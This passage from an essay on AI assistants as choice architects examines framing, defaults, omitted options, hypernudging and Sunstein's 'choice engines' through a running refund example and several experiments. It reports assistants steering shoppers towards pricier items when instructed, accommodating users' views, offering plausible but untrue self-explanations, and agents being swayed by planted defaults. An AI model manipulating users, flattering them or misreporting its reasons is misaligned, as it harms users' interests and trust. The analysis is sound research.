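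A stricter rule, which Kanwal and Tran attribute to Carroll and others, would allow an assistant's policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences under consideration. Encouraging Sam to repay is worse than inaction according to Sam's preferences on the day, and encouraging Sam to spend is worse according to Sam's preferences a month earlier. Inaction always passes, and it would often be the only option that does. The rule would protect Sam from being talked into anything, but it would not much help someone who has asked for advice.

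A more practical option is to collect evidence that the assistant has had less chance to influence. Anderson and colleagues propose measuring regret and progress towards goals some time after a conversation. The assistant can influence regret just as it can influence approval, but reassuring Sam doesn't reduce the balance on Sam's card. If Sam set the goal of repaying before the assistant began giving advice, a lower balance is fairly good evidence that the advice helped. Developers could also compare similar users whose assistants encouraged different choices. If those who repaid and those who spent are equally glad a year later, their approval gives no reason to steer the next user either way.

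## How a conversational assistant arranges a user's choices

An assistant can encourage Sam to repay the card without recommending it. It might mention repayment first, describe the interest as money lost, or offer to make the transfer. It also has to leave out nearly everything Sam could do with $1,000, because a complete list would be endless. Like the cafeteria director, it has to arrange the options somehow, though it can often pick a less slanted arrangement.

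| Means of steering | Towards repaying | Towards a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Which options it names | The card and a savings account | Lisbon and Rome |
| Their order | Repaying comes first | The trip comes first |
| Gain or loss wording | "You're losing $240 a year" | "Waiting costs 66 cents a day" |
| One recommendation or several | Only repaying | Repaying and four different trips |
| The offered next step | "Shall I send it to the card?" | "Shall I look for flights?" |
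| An added question or delay | "Do you still want to clear the debt?" | "Which dates would suit you?" |
| Timing | It raises the subject a month before the refund | It waits until the money arrives |
| What it does without further instructions | It pays the card | It leaves the money in the current account |

Most of these have counterparts on a form or in a shop. The offered next step resembles a default, because it makes one option almost effortless. For someone with a β of 0.81, repaying feels worth about $1,004 on the day. If arranging the payment takes twenty minutes, which this person values at $10, repaying feels worth only $994 and they spend the refund. If the assistant offers to arrange it for them, they repay. Sam, whose β is 0.7, would spend the refund even with the offer.

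### Two accurate answers

Suppose Sam asks what to do with a $1,000 refund. One assistant replies that Sam's credit card charges 24% interest, so leaving $1,000 on it costs $240 a year, and offers to pay it off today. Another replies that $1,000 would cover a week in Portugal, and that Sam could still clear the card within a year by paying $95 a month, at a cost of about $135 in interest. It offers to look for flights.

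Both answers are accurate. The interest figures differ because the first assumes the debt stays at $1,000, while the second assumes Sam pays it down every month. The second answer also depends on Sam making twelve payments on time, which someone with present bias may keep putting off.

In the model of present bias, Sam prefers to spend when the day comes, whichever answer Sam reads, because wording has no effect. The first answer would have to make the saving feel about 15% larger to change Sam's mind, but a much smaller increase would sway someone who was nearly undecided. We need experiments to find out whether wording has such an effect in conversation.

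### What experiments with people have found

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make decisions through a chatbot. The chatbot first had either an easy conversation with each participant, such as one with yes-or-no questions about music, or a demanding one that required them to keep track of several artists' fees and ratings. It then gave them an unrelated choice.

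Some of these choices tested framing, the effect of describing the same options differently. Others tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. Pilli and Nallur report standardised effect sizes. If half of people would pick an option under one description, these effect sizes would correspond to the following shares picking it under the other.

| Choice and what varied | After an easy conversation | After a demanding one |
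|---|---|---|
| Two risky plans, with outcomes worded differently | 60% | 83% (significant) |
| Restaurants, with distance in miles or minutes | 64% | 57% |
| Car or public transport, with or without a mention of sustainability | 61% | 77% (significant) |
| A budget, with one division as the status quo | 85% (significant) | 86% (significant) |
| An investment, with one option as the status quo | 54% | 52% |
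| A college job, with one post as the status quo | 72% (significant) | 77% (significant) |

The status quo effects are better supported, since two of the three appeared after both kinds of conversation. The chatbot only described one option as the existing arrangement. This was not a default in the strict sense, because participants still had to give an answer. An assistant does something similar when it asks whether Sam wants to "keep" the money in the current account.

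Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation can strengthen framing effects, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. They analysed framing answers from 548 people, split across three problems with four versions each, or about 46 people per group. By a rough calculation, neither of the two apparent increases clearly exceeds what chance could produce in groups of that size. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody had asked the chatbot for advice.

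The way an assistant words a fact can affect users' choices even when stating it plainly does not. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, ran two experiments in which 529 people chose an instant coffee or a hotel. All the options matched participants' stated preferences, and a language model had written a reason for recommending each one. Adding plain information about sustainability left choices essentially unchanged. When the model framed the same information more persuasively, 69% chose a more sustainable option, and when it appealed to what other people choose, 67% did.

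Participants thought better of the explanations that included the plain information, but that information did not change what they chose. Their opinion of an explanation was therefore a poor guide to its influence. Participants read the reasons beside the products rather than in a conversation, but an assistant could easily use the same technique by telling Sam that many people put their refunds towards debt.

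The best human evidence on order concerns the order of information, not of options. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to judge a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags that a friend wanted them to buy. Participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order, and rated the product after each. The summary influenced them more when it came first. The reviews had similar influence in either position and could displace an impression the summary had created.

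People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even where the summary had affected them more. An assistant that gives its verdict before the details may therefore influence Sam more than Sam realises. But the participants made no real purchases. The researchers had also reversed the meaning of some real summaries to create positive and negative versions, so the summaries could contradict the reviews more sharply than usual.

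In an experiment reported in *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search. Others had help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget. The people with AI help spent more, but their purchases had no better user ratings. The version instructed to steer them raised spending by more than a euro on average.

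Zac and Gal attribute this partly to which products people saw. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while the assistants favoured established brands, which often cost more. The steering version also used slightly warmer language. It told one person looking for a black T-shirt that a more expensive one might save money "in the long run".

The experiment is good evidence that assistants can change what people spend, but it doesn't separate the effect of the selection from the effect of the wording. User ratings are also a rough measure of quality, since buyers may give a €9 shirt and a €14 shirt the same star rating because they expect less of the cheaper one.

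Speaking to an assistant may make people more impatient than typing to one. In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) had 218 students place an imaginary order for an iPad, with delivery in 14 days for $2.75 or in two days for $11.75. Of those who spoke to a voicebot, 51.9% chose the faster delivery, compared with 23.8% of those who typed to a chatbot with the same script and 23.2% of those who used a web page.

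In another of their experiments, people who listened to a voicebot later recognised fewer of the prices than people who read a web page, but just as many of the product's benefits. A spoken answer might likewise leave Sam picturing Portugal clearly but only vaguely remembering the interest rate. These voicebots followed fairly rigid scripts, and the effect was weaker when people spoke to a human, so a more fluent voice assistant might do less harm. Typing to an assistant, at least, did not make people pay more for speed.

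### When the assistant chooses

If Sam tells an assistant to "deal with the refund", the assistant has to fill in what Sam left out. It may use the money to pay off Sam's credit card, make only the minimum payment, or ask Sam what to do. An assistant that buys something also has to pick a seller, and its usual choice stands unless Sam objects.

Those habits may make people's choices more alike. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared over 10,000 choices of films, books and podcasts by 348 people with choices AI agents made on their own. According to its full title, using such agents reduces the distinctiveness and diversity of people's choices. This does little harm if Sam likes what most people like, but a user with unusual tastes has more reason to give detailed instructions.

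The order of a list can also affect the assistant's own recommendations. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), which tested only models and not people, found that on average models recommended a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often when it was fifth on the list than when it was first. Position made almost no difference for most models, but one favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.

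Order had a far larger effect in *The Default Trap* (2026), which tested agents that use software tools in airline and retail tasks. Reversing a list of accounts made agents between 63 and 98 percentage points less likely to select the account they had usually picked. In one case, the rate fell from 96.7% to zero. When the researchers specified a priority among the accounts, the agents almost always followed it, whichever way the list was ordered. Perhaps order matters less for hotels because a model can also compare their prices and other features. If so, stating a clear preference gives users some protection from the order of a list they never see.

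Wording can influence models too. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), models played two games in which one choice was already filled in. They kept the prefilled choice more often when the wording resembled an instruction and less often when it resembled permission. A summary of *ai agents are sensitive to nudges* on the MIT Media Lab's website reports that models were far more responsive to nudges than humans were, and that weak cues moved them towards worse outcomes as well as better ones. The writer of a web page that Sam's assistant reads may therefore influence Sam's purchase even if Sam never sees the page.

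### Options the user never hears about

A nudge, by definition, leaves every option open. In a cafeteria, diners can find both the cake and the fruit, wherever the director puts them. But Sam can't see what an assistant leaves out. Suppose another card would take over the debt for a 3% fee and charge no interest for a year. Sam could then take the trip and owe $1,030 in a year instead of $1,240. An assistant that mentions only the trip and repayment leaves this option open, but Sam will miss it unless someone else brings it up.

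*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) describes language models as "emergent choice architects" because they put together a short list of brands that nobody explicitly selected. A marketer can see how prominent a brand is in a shop by looking at the shelf, but with a language model has to collect answers and check which brands appear. A user who reads one answer has much less evidence of how prominent a brand is.

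Not every omission should count as a lost option, because an adviser has to leave things out to be brief. Saghai's comparison between brands of toothpaste and universities suggests that an omission matters if the person might well have preferred the missing option, or if that option would have led to further choices. Leaving out a tenth hotel in Lisbon does no harm, but leaving out the cheaper card is serious if the assistant could have found it.

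Sam can ask in a few words what else is possible, but first has to suspect that something is missing. The options an assistant names are open in the sense that libertarian paternalism needs. If it leaves others out, it should at least make clear that its list is partial.

### Can people easily ignore the advice?

Ignoring an answer takes no effort, so an assistant's advice easily passes the test that the forty-minute form failed. But people may follow advice because they trust its source, as some employees seem to have done with their company's preset fund. If an assistant sounds like an expert, Sam may not feel free to disagree.

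The evidence on how conversational assistants arrange users' choices is mixed. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Including the human advisers, 572 people took part.

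People found ChatGPT much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet those who talked to it chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but the figures are compatible with ChatGPT reducing donations by as much as £10.

ChatGPT had no instructions to push people in either direction. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The experiment therefore shows that people can trust an assistant's advice without changing what they do, but it did not test how they would respond to an assistant instructed to influence them.

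Zac and Gal found nearly the opposite. Shoppers with AI help reported less trust than those using search but spent more. Trust in an assistant is evidently a poor measure of its influence. In the donation experiment, the amount people first intended to give strongly predicted their final decision, whereas few shoppers have firm views about a T-shirt. This fits Saghai's suggestion that people resist a nudge more easily when it goes against a settled preference, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

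An assistant can also try again after a user rejects a nudge. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, worry that a system which collects feedback and quickly rearranges the options may never let people "go their own way", as Thaler and Sunstein intended. A person might reject any particular nudge but always face another. Suppose each attempt to get Sam to repay has a one-in-five chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about two in three, even though Sam could easily have refused each one.

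A form that people can refuse only once doesn't have this problem. The problem is a good reason to judge how easily people can refuse across a whole conversation, or several, rather than in each answer separately. In the donation experiment, though, ChatGPT affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it.

### Is it paternalism if the user asked?

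If Sam asks what to do with the refund and the assistant recommends repaying it, the advice is not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because Sam has consented. It is still paternalistic by Sunstein and Thaler's broader definition if the developer designed the assistant to influence people for their own good.

Dworkin's version is more useful here because it raises the question of what Sam consented to. By asking for advice, Sam allowed the assistant to recommend a card and argue for it, but much less clearly allowed it to leave out the cheaper card because Sam might use that card to justify a holiday.

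| What Sam asks for | What the assistant does | Is it paternalistic in Dworkin's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about the refund | Recommends repaying and explains why | No, Sam asked for this |
| Advice about the refund | Hides the cheaper card so that Sam won't take the trip | Probably, since Sam didn't agree to this |
| Flights to Lisbon | Asks about the debt before searching | Slightly, if the question counts as interference |
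| Flights to Lisbon | Lists the flights that pay the bank a commission first | No, the motive is profit |

In the last case, the steering may still be wrong, and a defence of paternalism can't excuse it. The first case needs no such defence. Libertarian paternalism addressed when planners may influence people who haven't asked for help, and someone who asks for advice has already settled part of that question. When Sam asks for advice, we should care more about whether the assistant answers honestly and based on what Sam wants.

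The template fits the third case best. Sam hasn't asked about money, but the question takes only a few seconds to answer and may prevent a decision Sam would regret. The question is much like the confirmation question before an instalment purchase, and we can weigh its benefits and drawbacks in the same way.

### Steering that nobody intended

An assistant might favour well-known brands even though nobody at the company that built it chose this. The habit could come from its training text or from the answers that raters preferred. It can still count as a nudge, because a nudge must have a predictable effect but need not be intended. A single answer may be hard to predict, but researchers can measure a tendency across thousands of answers, as the hotel study did for list position.

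But an accidental habit is not paternalism. If training happened to make an assistant mention debt first, this might help Sam, but nobody would have chosen it for Sam's good. The argument for libertarian paternalism assumes that a choice architect compared the arrangements and had some reason to think one of them better.

Once a developer learns that its model favours the first hotel in a list by 26 points, it can retrain the model, shuffle the lists, or leave things as they are. Leaving the bias in place then becomes a decision, much as it is for a cafeteria director who knows how her display affects what people choose. A developer that never tests for such biases should still be held responsible for them, because testing is well within its power.

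### Who is the choice architect?

Mills and Sætra define a choice architect as whoever, or whatever, selects the design most likely to achieve a given objective. They argue that a machine can do this. For example, Facebook's news feed picked about 300 of some 1,500 possible posts for each user every day by predicting what the user would find interesting, a selection no employee could have made.

A conversational assistant fits this definition less well. When a language model answers Sam, it doesn't ordinarily list possible answers and calculate which would make Sam most likely to repay. Most of the selection happened earlier, when the developer trained the model on ratings of its answers, and the raters weren't measuring what happened to anyone's debt. An assistant instructed to sell more expensive shirts fits much better, because someone has set an objective and the model finds ways to meet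 it.

Mills and Sætra insist that people remain responsible even when a machine arranges the choices. They describe a restaurant whose app learns to show each customer a different menu to maximise profit. Nobody can explain why a customer got a particular menu. A "veil of complexity" hides the people involved, but those people still made five kinds of decision, each of which has a counterpart in Sam's case.

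| What people decide | In Sam's case |
|---|---|
| How to program the system | The developer decides how to train the model |
| Where to use it | The bank puts it in its app |
| What it should aim for | The developer rewards certain answers, and the bank may add a goal of its own |
| What it may change | The bank lets it order the options but not set the interest rate |
| What data it uses | People write, select and rate the text it learns from |

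This is a convincing reply to a company that blames its algorithm. It is less helpful when several companies are involved, because each can blame another. The developer can say that the bank wrote the instructions, and the bank can say that the developer trained the model. A travel site that decides the order of the flights the assistant reads may influence Sam more than the developer or the bank does.

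Mills and Sætra treat responsibility as depending on control, which suggests that each party should be responsible for what it controls. The bank should be responsible for the goals it gives the assistant, the developer for behavior that appears in every product built on its model, and the travel site for the order in which it lists flights. Sam's wording also affects the assistant's answer, but Sam can hardly be responsible for influences that the others hide.

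Mills and Sætra would ask anyone who deploys such a system whether they could predict and explain how it would nudge a randomly chosen person. A cafeteria director usually could, but a developer usually couldn't explain a single answer to Sam. The developer could still find out how often the assistant recommends repaying to people in Sam's position, and whether the answer changes when the order of the options is switched.

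### Asking the assistant for reasons

Unlike a diner who sees the cake at the front of a dessert display, Sam can ask an assistant why it mentioned the card first, what it left out, and what someone who disagreed would say. Mills and Sætra fear that automated choice architecture will make it harder for architects to explain themselves to the people they influence. Their main examples in 2022 were feeds, search results and recommendation lists, which users couldn't question.

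An assistant's explanation of its own behaviour deserves some caution. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it can be plausible without identifying what caused the order of the options. If training or the bank's instructions put the card first, the assistant may still explain the order only in terms of Sam's finances, and seem sincere.

Reasons for the choice itself are easier to check. If the assistant says that repaying saves $240 a year, Sam can multiply $1,000 by 24%, and it doesn't matter why the assistant brought it up. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT gave reasons for its recommendations much more often than human advisers did. People also asked it more questions, both factual and ethical. Saghai doesn't count this kind of persuasion as nudging, so in his usage this part of a conversation falls outside the template.

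Questioning helps less if the assistant just adopts the user's view. When the researchers put the donation decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation it suggested giving much less. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated the people it was talking to. If Sam objects that a holiday is overdue, an assistant may drop the case for repaying, even though the interest rate hasn't changed. Sam would learn more by asking for the best case for each option before revealing a preference.

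## Sunstein's proposal for AI choice engines

An assistant that stops making the case for repaying as soon as Sam objects does nothing about Sam's present bias. Sunstein wants AI tools that address this bias. He briefly described such tools, which he calls choice engines, in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed the idea in *Brave New World?*, published in a law journal in 2025. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he connects it to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who both defended letting people choose for themselves.

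### What a choice engine does

A choice engine uses information about a person's situation and preferences to recommend one or more options. Someone shopping for a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for at least eight hours on a charge. The engine then suggests laptops that qualify. This may not require AI, since a simple program could look up what similar buyers preferred, but Sunstein thinks a large language model could also serve as a choice engine. He suggests that people might use choice engines to pick dogs, shoes, mystery novels and romantic partners.

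Sunstein's main example is buying a car. The buyer describes their habits, preferences and values, and within seconds the engine ranks three cars as Good, Better and Best, with an explanation. It could also label a single car "Best For You" and show others on request. If a car costs more to buy but less to run, the engine can show when the buyer would pay each cost. It could also count harm to other people, for example by adding $100 for every ton of carbon emissions, either by default or only if the buyer asks.

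Sunstein tried the idea on ChatGPT in 2024, asking for a mid-size car with good fuel economy. It listed seven, from hybrids that get about 50 miles per gallon to a petrol car that gets 29. He thought the answer was pretty good, but it gave no prices or running costs, so it would have done little to help a buyer who neglects future fuel bills. He also asked which breed of dog would suit someone with a suburban house who likes large dogs, and was pleased that the eight suggestions almost perfectly matched his tastes. Sunstein could judge the list because he knows a lot about dogs, but someone who needs the engine's help can't check its answer this way.

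Sunstein illustrates what a choice engine might correct with a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. Present bias alone would rarely make anyone refuse it. A buyer who valued future savings at 70 percent of their amount (a β of 0.7), with no other discounting, would still value them at $5,600. Sunstein also cites a study in which car buyers gave each dollar of future fuel costs, after ordinary discounting, only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Even at 16 cents, this car would be worth the extra $800.

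If a hybrid costs $1,500 more than a petrol car and saves $3,000 after ordinary discounting, some buyers would value those savings at only $480 to $1,170 and turn it down. But Sunstein acknowledges other research in which buyers pay close attention to fuel costs. A choice engine therefore can't assume that everyone who picks the petrol car has overlooked something.

### How paternalistic would it be?

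Sunstein distinguishes choice engines that only offer a menu from mildly, moderately and highly paternalistic ones. He illustrates the stronger versions with pension plans but doesn't define the mild one, so the table's example of a mildly paternalistic engine is a guess.

| Version | What it might do | Can people easily choose otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Not paternalistic | List plans that fit what the employee has said | Yes |
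| Mildly paternalistic | Recommend one plan, or make it the default | Yes |
| Moderately paternalistic | Add warnings, confirmation questions and extra clicks before a high-fee plan | Usually, but it depends how many clicks |
| Highly paternalistic | Forbid every plan but one, or make the others extremely hard to get | No |

Sunstein calls the barriers in the moderate version "light patterns", in contrast to "dark patterns", which steer customers into harmful choices. The name makes it easy to overlook that the barriers also hinder people with a good reason to pick the high-fee plan. A few extra clicks are probably compatible with libertarian paternalism, but the highly paternalistic version isn't.

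Sunstein also says that the law might authorise or require choice engines. If car dealers had to offer one, buyers could still ignore its recommendation. A law that made buyers follow the recommendation would be a mandate, however much information the engine had about them.

### The argument

Written out as premises, the case for choice engines is:

1. People differ, so a measure that treats everyone alike helps some and harms others.
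2. AI can fit its recommendations to each person.
3. AI need not share people's present bias.
4. People can still choose something else.

Therefore choice engines can increase people's welfare and preserve their autonomy.

The first premise is the best supported. Sunstein relies on the studies of calorie counts and drink labels, in which the people with the biggest problems often benefited least. Fuel-economy standards raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Obama administration estimated the benefits of one set of standards at $633 billion, including $529 billion that drivers would save on fuel. Sunstein thinks such savings could plausibly justify a mandate if many buyers neglect them. But some drivers care more about other features, and he thinks a mandate would be crude, while an engine could help each buyer find a suitable car.

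Personalised measures won't necessarily do better. Sunstein warns that an engine relying on a few facts, such as age and income, could be nearly as crude as a uniform rule. He doubts that anyone can easily say which pension plan is right for a risk-averse man of fifty with two children and a salary of $150,000, but he thinks an engine could rule out many plans. That use is more convincing, because recognising a bad plan takes much less knowledge than finding the best one.

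### Personalising the advice or the delivery

The behavioural scientist Stuart Mills points out that choice architects can personalise either the option they steer people towards or the method they use. If a bank steers Sam towards repaying but leaves Kim alone, it personalises the choice. If it steers both towards repaying, but warns Sam about interest and tells Kim what other customers do, it personalises the delivery.

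Most of Sunstein's examples personalise the choice. He also imagines personalising how the choice is presented, through a "Keep It Simple" engine and a "Tell Me Everything" engine. Each buyer's default would be based on which engine the AI thinks they would choose if informed and unbiased.

Fitting the message to each customer and fitting the advice to each customer have very different effects when the advice may be wrong. In a hypothetical example, a bank advises 1,000 customers to repay a debt, which is bad advice for a quarter of them. One standard message persuades 20% of customers, while messages fitted to each customer persuade 40%. If the bank also fitted the advice to each customer, it would be wrong for only a tenth of customers.

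| | Standard message | Message fitted to each customer |
|---|---|---|
| Same advice for everyone | 150 follow good advice, 50 follow bad advice | 300 follow good advice, 100 follow bad advice |
| Advice fitted to each customer | 180 follow good advice, 20 follow bad advice | 360 follow good advice, 40 follow bad advice |

Better delivery doubles the number of people who follow advice, whether the advice is good or bad. It doesn't require knowing what is good for anyone. To personalise the delivery, the bank only has to learn what Sam responds to, and it could use the same knowledge to sell Sam a loan.

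In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for nudges that a system keeps adjusting as it collects data about a person and about many others. A salad at the front of a cafeteria is in the same place for every customer, but a hypernudge can differ for each person and change from moment to moment. Yeung argues that this makes hypernudges far more powerful than ordinary nudges.

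An assistant could do this within one conversation. If Sam ignores a warning about interest, it might bring up last month's plan instead. If its first attempt had a one-in-five chance of working, and that chance rose by five percentage points after each refusal, the chance that at least one of five attempts worked would be about five in six. It would be about two in three if the assistant learned nothing from the refusals. Yeung's argument covers how such systems work but not how much they affect people.

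### Is AI less biased than the people it advises?

Sunstein claims only that AI "need not" suffer from present bias, and this is clearly true of some programs. A program that adds the price of a car to five years of fuel costs gives every dollar the same weight, whenever the buyer pays it. But an unbiased program can still carry out a biased request. If Sam asks for flights on the day a refund arrives and the assistant books them, the booking results from Sam's present bias even if the assistant has none.

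Sunstein accepts that language models may also have biases, and adds that some may be unlike any human bias. Researchers have studied in particular whether nudges influence models that choose on someone's behalf.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game that other researchers had already tried on people. Players choose between baskets of prizes, and each type of prize is worth a different number of points. The contents are hidden, but players can spend points to find out how many of a given prize a basket holds. In one version, the game offers the basket with the most prizes as the default, regardless of how much each prize is worth.

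People picked that basket about 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% when it was. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, picked the default essentially every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate, although Gemini usually declined the default and then often chose the same basket anyway. In another version, the game suggested a basket at the start. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the rates for the models ranged from 62% to 99%. When the suggestion came after a player had chosen, most models still followed it more often than people did, but two followed it less.

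Following a nudge can help. The default basket was usually a good choice, and when the game offered it, GPT-4o's average score rose from about 163 points to 180, while people's rose from 161 to 175. But the game picked its early suggestions at random, and with those each model averaged between 137 and 159 points, well below people's average of 172. An agent that accepts suggestions this readily does well only if whoever makes them has chosen well.

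Those models are now old, and they played a text game. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models as agents that operate a web browser. Each of 3,600 agents bought six groceries from a simulated shop, choosing between two products each time. Sometimes the shop had already selected one of the products, and sometimes it described one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers also varied whether the models reasoned at length before acting.

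| | No nudge | Product already selected | Highest customer satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | About 50% chose the target product | 92% | 96% |
| With extensive reasoning | About 50% | 86% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the default but slightly strengthened that of the satisfaction label. There were large differences between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning but only 48% with it, no more often than chance. With GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised the share of choices that followed the satisfaction label from 91% to 99%. Halimeh and colleagues report that their agents responded more strongly to both nudges than people had in the original experiment.

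These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a good choice engine. The researchers told the agents to pick their preferred products but not what the user liked, so the agents had little other information to use. High customer satisfaction is also a sensible reason to buy one carton of milk over another. The result for defaults is more worrying, because a shop's selection of a product is not reliable evidence of its quality. However, agents in the airline and retail tests followed an explicit priority almost regardless of list order, so an engine given its user's preferences may also resist defaults better.

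Sellers have a reason to write for such agents. Frey and Ethayarajh analysed more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They measured how much a listing's text helps predict whether an AI model would select the product. After ChatGPT's release, this measure increased by more than 40% of the maximum possible amount, while a study with human readers found little or no change. The measure can also rise because rejections become easier to predict, and sellers may have copied successful listings without thinking about AI. Even so, a choice engine that reads these listings depends on text that seems to be adapting to AI readers.

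A choice engine could therefore correct Sam's present bias and still be easier for a shop to steer than Sam is. Sam gains only if the engine's mistakes cost less than the ones it corrects. If it saves Sam $900 on fuel by recommending a hybrid, Sam still comes out ahead when it picks the wrong brand of milk, but could lose more than that if it accepts whatever loan the car dealer has preselected.

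### McCord's objection

Better engineering might fix these problems. In *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay replying to *Liberal AI*, Brendan McCord argues that choice engines would then be more dangerous, because people would have every reason to rely on them.

According to McCord, Sunstein reads Mill as arguing that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances better than outsiders do. If AI comes to know those circumstances better than they do, this reason for leaving people alone gets weaker. But Sunstein also remarks that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and McCord thinks he then ignores the romantic side. Mill also believed that people develop judgement only by making choices, just as they strengthen muscles only by using them.

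Someone who accepts an engine's choice of car may get a better car than they would have picked, but they haven't had to compare the options or work out what they care about. McCord agrees that this hardly matters if it happens once. If it happens with every important decision for ten years, he argues, people will still be free to overrule the engine but will no longer have the judgement to do it well.

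McCord makes a similar complaint about Sunstein's use of Hayek. If knowledge is scattered among millions of people, a powerful enough AI might gather it up. McCord replies that much of this knowledge doesn't exist until people make choices, live with the results and adjust, so they never produce it if an engine chooses for them.

McCord's other main objection is that the engine will decide what counts as a mistake. Sunstein wants it to recommend what people would choose if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". That requires judging whether a taste for immediate pleasure is a bias or simply what a person values.

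Suppose Sam is choosing between a petrol car and a hybrid that costs $1,500 more but saves $2,400 in fuel over eight years. From Sam's earlier purchases, the choice engine estimates that Sam values each dollar of future savings at 50 cents.

| How the engine interprets the missing 50 cents | What it takes the savings to be worth | Its recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All preference | $1,200 | Petrol, by $300 |
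| Half preference, half bias | $1,800 | Hybrid, by $300 |
| All bias | $2,400 | Hybrid, by $900 |

Sam says and does the same things in every row. The engine ranks the hybrid first once it treats more than a quarter of the missing value as bias, but Sam's purchases don't show how much of that value it should treat as bias.

McCord expects the problem to grow. After Sam has followed the engine's advice for years, the advice will have shaped what Sam wants, so Sam's wishes and the advice will agree more and more. He calls this transfer of priorities "Constitutional drift" and says it would feel to Sam like becoming more rational. As the engine improves, deferring to it becomes more sensible, and Sam gets less practice at judging alone. Sam would then struggle to notice if the engine began to serve someone else. McCord also predicts that people who already deliberate well will use engines as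 tools while others hand over their judgement, making the ability to govern oneself more unequal.

### How Sunstein could answer

Sunstein's older claim that nudges save people's limited time and attention for what concerns them most partly answers the charge that skills weaken from disuse. This is persuasive for cars, because most people buy one only every few years, too seldom to stay skilled at it, and they exercise their judgement far more at work and with their families. It is less persuasive if engines also choose careers, medical treatments or romantic partners, because people would then have few decisions left that could use the saved attention. McCord cites experiments in which AI help weakened learning or made people overrate their own performance, but none of them followed people who used a choice engine.

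The best reply to the second charge comes from Sunstein's exchange with Sugden, in which Sunstein compares a nudge to a GPS device. The driver picks the destination and the device finds the route, so it makes the driver better off by the driver's own judgment. It is paternalistic only in the presumption that its route is better than the one the driver would have chosen.

The comparison with a GPS device works when a person knows their goal and only needs to find the means. If Sam wants the car with the lowest total cost over eight years, the engine can calculate it and Sam can check the result. But people often work out what they want while making a purchase, such as how much comfort is worth to them, whereas a GPS device only finds a route to a destination the driver has already chosen. Sam may accept every fuel bill in the table and still weigh next year's money differently than the engine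 does.

Sunstein holds that rational people add up their well-being over their whole lives. He rejects the alternative, but acknowledges that someone might regard their future self as a different person who deserves less consideration, in which case ignoring the future wouldn't be an error. Many people would agree with Sunstein. But an engine built on his principle applies it to Sam whether or not Sam accepts it, which is much of McCord's complaint.

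But McCord goes too far in saying that the engine must decide. It could show that the hybrid costs $1,500 more now and $900 less in total, and let Sam decide how much the delay matters. Sunstein similarly suggests that engines could show when costs arise and give rankings with and without counting harm to others. Experience can also correct the engine, since Sam will find out if it recommends an unreliable car, even after following its advice many times.

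However, reporting the figures may do nothing about present bias, which was one of the main reasons for wanting a choice engine. To counter that bias, the engine has to give Sam's future savings more weight than Sam does when choosing. It has more authority to do that if Sam asked it to beforehand.

### Do people hand over their judgement?

The largest study of this question, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked at an AI assistant rather than a choice engine. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and another research group. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

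They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient who relies on the doctor's advice, but does no harm by acting as the patient would want.

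| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Any moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
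| The same, in conversations about health or about society and culture | About 5% for each |
| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

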